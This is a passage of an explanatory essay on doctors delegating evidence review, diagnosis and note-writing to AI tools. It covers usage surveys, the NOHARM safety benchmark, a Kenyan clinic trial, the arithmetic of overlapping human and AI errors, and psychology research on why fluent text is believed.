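# Delegating thinking to AI in medicine: hidden errors in fluent text and the loss of critical judgement

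## What doctors and researchers delegate to AI

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, doctors and medical researchers have used large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to look up evidence, suggest diagnoses, summarise patients' records and draft notes. Cognitive delegation means handing part of one's reasoning, such as finding, weighing or summarising evidence, to such a tool. It saves time and can turn up studies that a doctor would never have found alone.

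The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer. The software writes a draft, and the clinician accepts, rejects or revises it. But the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, wrote in 2024 that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Ashoo (2026) quotes that line in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* and asks whether doctors can still do the checking it assumes.

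### An invented consultation

In this invented case, a junior surgeon is looking after a 78-year-old man with a broken hip, heart failure and badly damaged kidneys. Heart failure is not her field, and it is late. She asks a medical AI tool what the evidence is for starting a certain heart failure drug. Within seconds she has a tidy paragraph that gives the percentage by which the drug reduces deaths and hospital admissions, recommends a starting dose and cites three trials. All three trials exist and the percentage is right. She prescribes the usual dose and orders no extra blood tests. But the paragraph left out that the trials had excluded patients whose kidneys worked as poorly as this man's.

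The error began with her question, which did not mention the patient's kidneys, but she had several chances to catch it. While reading the answer, she could have asked which patients the trials had enrolled. She could have opened one of the papers and found the exclusions in the methods section. Before signing the prescription, she could have checked the advice against what she knew about the patient, or called a pharmacist. A doctor who had managed many such patients unaided might have suspected a problem without looking anything up.

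### How the paragraph comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token it could add, picks one, appends it and repeats. Many current models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, using the same process.

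A language model does not look facts up when it generates text. It will usually state a dose correctly if that dose appears thousands of times in its training text. If the dose is rarely mentioned, the model may give a plausible but wrong one in an equally fluent sentence.

Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, an essay by a student of the physician Adam Cifu, explains the steps. The system searches a database of medical literature, pulls out the articles that best match the question and composes an answer from them. The matching commonly relies on cosine similarity. Software turns the question and each article into long lists of numbers, or vectors, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. It then scores each article by the angle between the two:

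cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the document's, and the score reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The score measures how much the topics overlap. It does not account for how large or recent the trial was, or whether a better one has since contradicted it.

The essay's example is the stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. For years doctors thought it obvious that they should open a blocked artery in patients with stable angina, a predictable chest pain on exertion. The COURAGE trial cast doubt on this, and the ISCHEMIA trial later added to the doubt. In the first years after COURAGE, a search ranked by topic would have turned up more papers for stenting than against it. The essay also cites Javadi and colleagues, who found that accuracy dropped by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted one another. The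 system blended the disagreement into its answer without showing it to the user. Developers can build in corrections, for instance by giving more weight to recent studies and stronger study designs.

Retrieval does seem to have dealt with the problem of made-up references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave 150 standardised prompts to OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based tool for clinicians, and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They did not test whether the papers support the claims attached to them, so the surgeon's three trials would have passed this check. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), a *JAMA* editorial pointed out in October 2026 that a reference does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted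 the study correctly or that the result applies to the patient.

### How many physicians use it, and for what

The American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* provides the most detailed recent figures from a professional body. Of the 1,692 US physicians surveyed in January and February 2026, 72% named at least one way they use AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Part of the latest rise may come from the questionnaire, because the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 after the 2024 survey. The AMA's press release slightly overstated use when it announced that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. That figure is the share with "any awareness or use", and it includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

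The shares for the commonest tasks were as follows.

| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
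| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

British and Irish surveys give lower numbers, though they asked different questions and mostly asked them earlier. The Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians* found that in June 2025, 16% of 571 respondents used AI in clinical practice every day, 15% used it weekly and 30% never did. The college's *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI* reports that 69% of 305 physicians use personal access to AI tools to ask clinical questions. Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* puts the share at 28% of more than 2,100 British general practitioners: 13% use tools their practice provides, 11% use tools they found themselves, and 4% use both. In Ireland the figure was 58% in a survey by the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland and the consultancy EY (2026). In Britain at least, a good deal of this use involves tools that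 no employer has chosen or checked.

Questions about evidence top the AMA's list, and they are often ordinary. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* gives two examples from NBC News. One physician wanted to know whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medicine. Another wanted to confirm that a spinal fracture called for a CT scan rather than an X-ray.

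In October 2026, Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published a much larger study in *JAMA*, analysing about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians had put to OpenEvidence since January 2024. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 33.1% of physicians' queries were about treatment and management and only 13.9% about diagnosis. Clinicians with under ten years in practice were the heaviest users, sending 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty or more. About 70% of surgeons' queries, like the one in the invented case, concerned something other than surgery. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that the share of questions outside the doctor's own field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine.

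Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data, and the study counted questions without judging the answers. The pattern is still worrying in one respect, because doctors ask most readily about subjects on which they are least able to spot a wrong answer. A right answer also helps them most on those subjects, so this is not a reason to ask less. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators of these tools have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions rather than real ones. They built their own blinded evaluation from 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted.

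In differential diagnosis, the doctor enters the symptoms and findings, and the model returns a list of conditions that could explain them, usually with the most likely first. Record summaries condense years of letters, test results and prescriptions into a page. To draft notes with AI, doctors mostly use an ambient scribe, software that listens to the consultation and writes it up. *The augmented physician* (Bouabida, Chaves and Anane, 2026) cites a study of 263 physicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, and after-hours paperwork fell by nearly an hour a day. The study compared results before and after a single month of use, so some of the improvement may be due to novelty.

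Much of the work of writing a patient's note is clerical for an experienced doctor, but for a student it is also practice. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* points out that turning a patient's story into an assessment and a plan takes the kind of reasoning that builds clinical judgement, and that a learner who never drafts the note may never practise it.

Medical researchers delegate all or part of their literature reviews to AI. They use it to search databases, screen abstracts against the inclusion criteria, copy out results and write the synthesis. The AMA's figures do not measure this use because the AMA asked physicians about their practice. An error in a review can spread further than one made at the bedside, because other doctors read the review and act on it, and other AI tools may retrieve and use it.

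Doctors and researchers delegate reading to AI in large part because there is so much to read. Bouabida and colleagues give estimates that the doubling time of the indexed medical literature fell from about 50 years in 1950 to seven in 1980 and three and a half by 2010. They add that the foundations of practice change far more slowly and that much of the growth is in peripheral areas. Still, no one can read it all, and a doctor who refuses every summary won't necessarily read the originals instead.

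### Fast recognition and slow analysis

Knowing how doctors reason without AI helps show what they give up or keep when they delegate work to it. A common account, which *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) applies to medical training, distinguishes fast recognition (System 1) from slow analysis (System 2). In System 1, a doctor uses the symptoms to come up with one or more diagnoses almost at once. For example, a doctor who sees a band of blisters on one side of the chest automatically thinks of shingles. In System 2, the doctor gathers more evidence and tests the possible diagnoses against it. Tiredness, weight loss and a low sodium level do not immediately suggest a diagnosis, so the doctor has to work through a list.

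*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a perspective article from October 2026, treats the division between fast and slow thinking as a heuristic, not settled neuroscience, and stresses that an expert's quick recognition is mostly real skill built through deliberate practice. It hypothesizes that polished text has high processing fluency (it is easy to take in) and so invites quick, intuitive agreement when the reader should stop to check. Experts develop their intuition about patients over years of seeing them and learning how they fared, but their sense of whether a paragraph sounds right has not been trained that way.

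### Offloading, complacency and bias

In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental effort a task demands. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. A doctor who uses a calculator to work out a child's dose by weight is also offloading. She has chosen the drug, knows what the calculation is for, and would notice an answer ten times too large.

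*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* says offloading becomes delegation when the tool takes on the core work of synthesising evidence, listing diagnoses and forming the plan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, makes nearly the same distinction and calls this kind of delegation "cognitive outsourcing". The distinction is less clear in practice. Asking for "the evidence on this drug" feels like looking something up, but in answering, the AI selects which trials matter and combines their findings into a conclusion.

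Automation complacency and automation bias are both ways of relying too much on a tool, and people often confuse them. AHRQ describes complacency as poor monitoring of an automated system, especially a highly reliable one. For example, a doctor who used to compare a tool's summaries with the record might stop checking after six months without an error, and then miss an allergy that the tool gets wrong. Automation bias means giving too much weight to a tool's advice. A doctor might read a heart tracing carefully and judge it normal, then change her mind because the machine's printout says it shows a heart attack. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workload make automation bias more likely, and these same conditions lead hospitals to buy the tools.

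The resulting mistakes take two forms. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the surgeon prescribed the usual dose because it was in the AI's answer. An omission error is missing something because the tool's output left it out, as when she ordered no blood tests to monitor the kidneys because the answer didn't include them.

An omission error is a fault in what the user does, whereas a tool omission is a gap in the output. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a physician in a busy clinic who asks an AI tool to summarise the record of a patient who has become short of breath and to suggest possible explanations. The summary reads well but leaves out a recent change of medication, which is a tool omission. The physician makes an omission error only if she skips a question about new tablets that she would have asked without the summary, and so misses the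 change. A study that counts gaps in summaries therefore measures something different from a study that counts what doctors miss, and a hospital needs both numbers.

### Today's answer and next year's doctor

Each use described here raises the questions of whether clinicians notice errors in the AI's answers and whether they can still reason without AI a year later.

In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were concerned about loss of skill, or deskilling, in current students and residents, and 28% were concerned about it in themselves. In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus warns that even skilled physicians who grow complacent could fail to question a false or incomplete answer. Fares Alahdab, who teaches health informatics at the University of Missouri, is more concerned about learners who never develop the skill because AI has removed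 the difficulty.

Catching an AI tool's errors and keeping the ability to work without it are separate problems. A doctor may catch every mistake this year, while her knowledge is fresh, but slowly lose the ability to catch them. Even a doctor who keeps all her skill may sign off a bad paragraph at the end of a night shift. An afternoon's trial can test whether doctors notice errors, but testing whether they can still work without the tool takes months or years of follow-up.

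## Deciding which tasks to delegate

Whether a doctor should delegate a task to an AI tool depends on how accurate each of them is at that task and how much their errors overlap. A tool that fails on the same patients as the doctor can't correct her mistakes on those patients, however accurate it is on average. Comparisons of doctors with AI usually stress accuracy more than this overlap.

### A hundred invented cases

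Suppose a doctor and an AI tool each diagnose the same 100 patients. The doctor is right in 75 cases, the tool is right in 85, and both are wrong in 10. At least one of the two is therefore right in 90 cases, so both are right in 75 + 85 − 90 = 70.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 70 | 5 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 15 | 10 |

If the doctor always defers to the tool, she gets 85 cases right. She would get 90 if she always chose the right answer when either she or the tool had it, so her judgement can add at most five cases to what the tool achieves alone.

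That ceiling depends on how many cases the doctor and the tool both get wrong. With the same two accuracies, this could be anywhere from 0 to 15. At 15, the doctor also makes every mistake the tool makes, so overruling the tool can only do harm. If there is no overlap, someone who always chose correctly between the two would get all 100 cases right. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about four cases (0.25 × 0.15 × 100 = 3.75). The real overlap is probably larger, since some cases are hard for everyone. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* uses the term diagnostic complementarity in explaining when a radiologist and an AI together can do better than either alone.

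No doctor can choose perfectly, because she doesn't know which cell of the table a patient belongs to. She sees only whether the tool's answer matches hers. A match is reassuring, but both answers can be wrong. If the doctor and the tool make the same mistake in all 10 cases that both get wrong, one match in eight is a shared error.

The tool alone is right in 15 cases, and the doctor alone is right in five. Suppose she keeps three of her five right answers and accepts nine of the tool's 15. With the 70 cases they both get right, her total is 70 + 3 + 9 = 82, which is better than the 75 she would get alone but worse than the 85 she would get by always deferring to the tool. To beat the tool while keeping three of her own answers, she would have to accept at least 13 of its 15.

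*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes physicians' responses to AI advice with two rates. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that physicians corrected after seeing the advice, and the misleading rate is the share of initially right diagnoses that they wrongly changed. The "net benefit" is the correction rate minus the misleading rate. In the invented example, the correction rate is 9 out of 25, or 36%, and the misleading rate is 2 out of 75, or about 3%. The net benefit is 33 percentage points, but only seven more patients in 100 get the right diagnosis, because the two rates have different denominators.

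### Sorting tasks by who is reliable

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) divide clinicians' interaction with AI into four zones. The two accuracies by themselves also give four combinations, which offer a rough guide to what to delegate.

Delegation saves a little time at little risk when the doctor and the tool are both reliable, as with the usual adult dose of a common antibiotic. It helps most when the tool is reliable and the doctor is not, as in the hypothetical case of the surgeon with a question about heart failure.

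Doctors have the advantage in a lot of bedside work. A doctor can feel a rigid abdomen or sense that a patient is hiding how much he drinks, while a language model has only what somebody typed. Doctors may also be better at reading some images, at least compared with general-purpose models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a test in which five such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, interpreted a CT scan of the head. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed, which needs very different treatment, and put it on the wrong side of the brain. But a single scan can't establish an error rate, and several of those models have since had successors.

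If neither the doctor nor the AI is reliable, for instance when the doctor suspects a rare disease and half the test results are missing, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The doctor does better to gather more information or refer the patient.

A small change in the question can move a task from one group to another. For example, a tool may be reliable on heart failure drugs for the typical trial patient but unreliable for a man whose failing kidneys nobody mentioned. The surgeon can't tell from an average accuracy of 85% which kind of case she is dealing with.

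Toma and Yusupov object to delegating routine cases. They argue that clinical AI is reliable only on common presentations, so automating these leaves clinicians with only the hardest diagnoses and too little ordinary practice to maintain their expertise. Their worry about practice is reasonable, but their claim about rare cases is weaker for language models than for the narrow classifiers they mostly discuss, each of which can detect only the condition it was built for. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, five junior specialists diagnosed diseases in three tiers of rarity with and without AI. The AI helped particularly with rare diseases, where the specialists' unaided accuracy was most fragile. The sample is small, but the result suggests that AI can be useful beyond common presentations.

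### NOHARM and the advice that tools leave out

Generalists have always delegated some questions to specialists. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested how safely AI could answer such questions, and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) dates the full revision of their study to July 2026. (AMBOSS sells one of the tools tested.)

The researchers started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should not affect the right advice, producing 1,000 variants.

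Eight language models then proposed good and bad things a doctor might do in each case, and the team merged these into 4,249 distinct actions. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action and leaving it out could harm the patient. A rating of 3 or less means taking it could cause harm. For a simple urinary infection, a urine test and a standard antibiotic would rate high, and opioids for the pain would rate low. The study counted an error as severe only if all three raters did.

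A grading program, itself built on language models, matched each tool's written advice to the rated actions. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. The main score combines two quantities:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the tool's recommendations that the experts rated appropriate. Recall (R) is the share of the appropriate actions that the tool recommended. Both measures weight each action by severity, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Leaving out one action in the severe category therefore lowers recall as much as leaving out 24 mild ones.

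Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues calculated that the figure would be 37% if the doctor did nothing. Compared with doing nothing, the worst model reduced the rate by about a third, and the best tool reduced it by more than 90%. A hospital with a six-month wait for a specialist should compare the AI with the wait as well as with the specialist.

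More than 80% of the severe errors were things the tool left out, which are harder for a doctor to catch than bad recommendations. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue an immunotherapy drug after a severe reaction to the infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with protective medicines. A doctor can question the second plan because the dangerous step is written in it, but if a plan only lacks the referral, the doctor has to think of it unprompted.

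The rates don't measure how often AI harms real patients. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might also leave out of a short reply. The raters mostly worked in academic hospitals, and the cases were puzzling but seldom urgent.

The four retrieval-based tools had the lowest severe-error rates, with no significant differences among them. Every system performed somewhat worse when the researchers altered irrelevant details, but these four declined less. However, Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature Medicine* that general-purpose models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, so it remains unclear which kind of tool to choose.

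Published figures for NOHARM differ because the study has changed. The first version, from December 2025, covered 31 models, reported a highest severe-harm rate of 22.2% and attributed 76.6% of all errors to omission. A later version gave a highest rate of 22.6% for 28 models, and the July revision gave 24.6%. The set of models changed each time, so the rise isn't evidence that AI advice got worse. The omission figures aren't directly comparable either, because the newer one covers only severe errors. The 2025 version also reported that the best models beat generalist physicians on safety by 9.7 percentage points. The 2026 version includes a randomised study of physicians working with and without AI, which is more relevant to delegation.

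### What 101 generalists did with GPT-5.4

Earlier trials had used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a second trial, of 92 physicians making treatment and management decisions, GPT-4 raised scores by about 6.5 points (Goh and colleagues, 2025). These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between a model alone and a doctor using it has persisted.

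In April 2026, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully qualified physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order varied between physicians. The graders scored all 606 plans against the same expert ratings they had used for the models.

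Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. Some physicians with access to the AI never opened it, and the difference between those who used it and those who didn't was larger than the difference between conditions. Wu and colleagues point out that this second comparison is weaker evidence, because a doctor's skill and the difficulty of the case may influence whether she uses AI.

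The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. The conversations help to explain why. Physicians who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. Longer plans alone don't explain this, because the score also penalises harmful suggestions.

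So the physicians contributed things the model had missed, and the two sets of errors overlapped only partly. Yet the plans the physicians wrote captured only some of the benefit. They may have accepted some of the "ignored" advice without writing it down. Wu and colleagues suggest that generalists may not see counselling and follow-up as part of such a reply, even though the instructions asked for a complete one. A doctor who leaves out a two-week follow-up visit because it seems obvious still loses points.

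The same study also tested overlap using AI in both roles. When one model reviewed another's advice, the result was on average 2.6 percentage points better than when a model reviewed its own. Combinations of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing themselves, presumably because they make less similar mistakes. But the gains depended on a strong model going last, and a poorly ordered team could do worse than a good model alone.

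### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

Whereas NOHARM measured written plans, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to patients. The trial ran between April and July 2025 at clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and treat patients much as a general practitioner would, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

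AI Consult used GPT-4o, now an old model. It checked the record automatically as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a critical concern. The officer could accept, change or ignore the accompanying advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the difference was not statistically significant.

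The raw percentage was slightly higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another it was 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance distorts the raw percentages.

The trial also had little chance of detecting a small benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for any software. Their estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. They found no safety problem linked to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

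The officers' notes did improve. A panel of expert physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI. However, the software let officers copy AI suggestions into the record, so a better note isn't always a sign of better thinking. Correct use of antibiotics, for example, was no more common with AI.

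### Good advice that nobody follows

The panel also examined 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

Under-reliance means giving good advice less weight than it deserves, and these figures suggest it was common. Even if the 232 outright refusals included every output that the panel had rated neutral or worse, officers rejected safe and appropriate advice in at least 150 of them. The panel judged the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. In at least 484 of those, the officer must have followed the advice fully or in part, so perhaps officers often acted on one piece of the advice and skipped another that mattered.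 Some may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

Agweyu and colleagues accept that uneven use of the tool may have hidden some of its effect on patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study in the same network, supports this. It compared clinicians with and without a nearly identical tool over 39,849 visits, and those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda had worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool. According to iAfrica, clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and managers coached them and tracked the alerts they ignored.

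The two studies' findings are compatible. Korom and colleagues counted errors, whereas the later trial counted patients who did badly within two weeks. Most primary care patients get better in that time even if their treatment wasn't ideal, so a real drop in errors may barely change the share who do badly.

For a few patients, the difference can be very large. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the earlier study and that acting on the AI's alerts might have prevented both deaths. In one case, the clinician had ignored several red alerts. Ignoring advice therefore isn't automatically the cautious choice, though two deaths judged in hindsight can't show how many lives the tool would save.

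Heeding advice also takes time. In the earlier study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, according to iAfrica. In the later trial, it was 11 minutes in both groups. A clinic that wants its staff to weigh every warning has to give them time to do so.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

Hospitals usually keep a clinician "in the loop" to review whatever the AI produces. This practice reflects a long-standing principle in informatics that a human with a computer will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, points out that recent results contradict this principle, because on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to those same systems. According to AHRQ, one reason reviewers struggle is that once an AI has suggested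 a plausible diagnosis, a clinician may find it harder to think of others, a trap that psychologists call functional fixedness.

These findings alone don't show that the reviewer is a source of error whom hospitals should remove. The same article notes that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and that many of the participants had never used advanced generative AI. The tasks also begin with a written case. Wu and colleagues added clarifying information to theirs, so neither the models nor the physicians had to find out what was missing.

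In a clinic, somebody has to obtain the facts before AI can help. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. AI Consult could not have heard the murmur, but Njeri credits it with helping her catch the problem and thinks she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

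The Kenyan panel rated 42 of the 1,000 red-alert outputs as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinic that followed every alert automatically would have acted on all 42. Review helps if clinicians prevent more harm by rejecting bad advice than they cause by rejecting good advice. Blocking one fatal dose can outweigh many unnecessary refusals of a minor blood test.

*Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises Rodman and Zwaan's (2026) proposal to judge the clinician and the AI as a pair, by whether they reason better together than the clinician does alone. This is a better test than scoring the tool alone, but it is too lenient when the tool outperforms the clinician. The doctor with 82 right answers out of 100 would pass, although three more patients would have had the right diagnosis if she had deferred to the tool. A hospital should also compare the pair with the tool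 alone, separately for each task, because a doctor who adds nothing to a list of possible diagnoses may still be the only one who can examine the patient.

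## Reading the answer: why well-written text is easily believed

The surgeon in the invented consultation read a well-written paragraph and found nothing to doubt. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* hypothesises that readers are more likely to agree with such text because it is easy to understand. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea since the 1990s, mostly on students judging trivia statements, and their results are weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Studies of doctors reading AI explanations rarely separate the effects of style and content.

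### From easy reading to belief

Readers have some sense of how much effort reading takes. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists things that change this effort, including the contrast between print and page, the font, a writer's handwriting and a speaker's accent. When the effort is low, the reader gets a mild feeling that the statement is familiar or right. She seldom knows where the feeling came from. If she has to judge whether the statement is true, she takes the feeling as evidence that it is.

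The feeling may also determine whether she thinks any further. The conference abstract *Instinct vs Reason* proposes that a first answer arrives with a "Feeling of Rightness", and that how likely a person is to go on to slower analysis depends on the strength of this feeling. If so, the surgeon never considered opening the three trials because the paragraph felt right.

It is often reasonable to trust a claim more when it is easy to read. A reviewer for *Nature Communications* pointed out in a published *Peer Review File* (2026) that ease goes along with truth, since a claim is easier to process when it is coherent, fits what the reader knows and is widely shared. But people are bad at telling where the ease comes from. A cardiologist may find a sentence about heart failure easy to read because it matches twenty years of practice, which is some evidence that it is right. A sentence that is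 easy to read only because a language model phrased it well feels much the same, even though good phrasing is not evidence that it is right.

### Coloured statements about cities

In the founding experiment, *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to see on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often, although colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

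The effect of easy reading on belief may not be dependable either. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied the colour contrast of statements in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they didn't judge those statements any truer. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect might be less robust than psychologists had thought.

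There is firmer evidence that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect at 0.37 standard deviations across 182 studies and 31,184 participants, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The finding is about repetition rather than polished writing, but it may matter in a clinic because a doctor who puts similar questions to an AI tool every week will see the same claims repeatedly.

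Studies that vary the wording of a statement are more relevant to language models than studies that vary its colour. *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements* (2019) describes two experiments that repeated an earlier study in which people judged concretely worded statements truer than abstract ones. The effects were 0.08 and 0.11, and both confidence intervals included zero. The evidence that style by itself makes a statement more believable is therefore weak, at least for single sentences of trivia.

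### Whether hard reading makes people think

Text that is hard to read may encourage analysis. Alter and colleagues reported this effect in 2007, after giving 40 Princeton students three arithmetic problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

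The result appeared in more than 130 academic articles and at least three bestsellers, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled data from the original study and 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the difficult font to 0.05 more, which rules out a noticeable effect.

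Meyer and colleagues also found that the entire original difference came from one problem, about how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with the difficult font solved it, compared with four of the 20 with the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-font group had probably done unusually badly by chance.

The 2007 paper also included an experiment on syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a large later attempt by Klein and colleagues (2018) found an effect of −0.03, against 0.64 in the original. A few later tests did find an effect. Meyer and colleagues count one successful repetition of the syllogism result against four failures. Two of these researchers also repeated an earlier finding that fonts influence football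 bets, but the effect was tiny and vanished when they phrased the question differently. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) reports some benefit for decisions that depend on how the options are worded, but also describes tests that found no reliable effect. Meyer and colleagues say difficult fonts may help people remember what they read, which is a different benefit.

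In the pooled data, people who read the problems in a difficult font spent 53 seconds on them instead of 50 and did no better, so slower reading isn't necessarily more careful. A hospital therefore can't expect doctors to catch more errors if it displays AI answers in a difficult font.

### Why a model sounds equally sure when it is wrong

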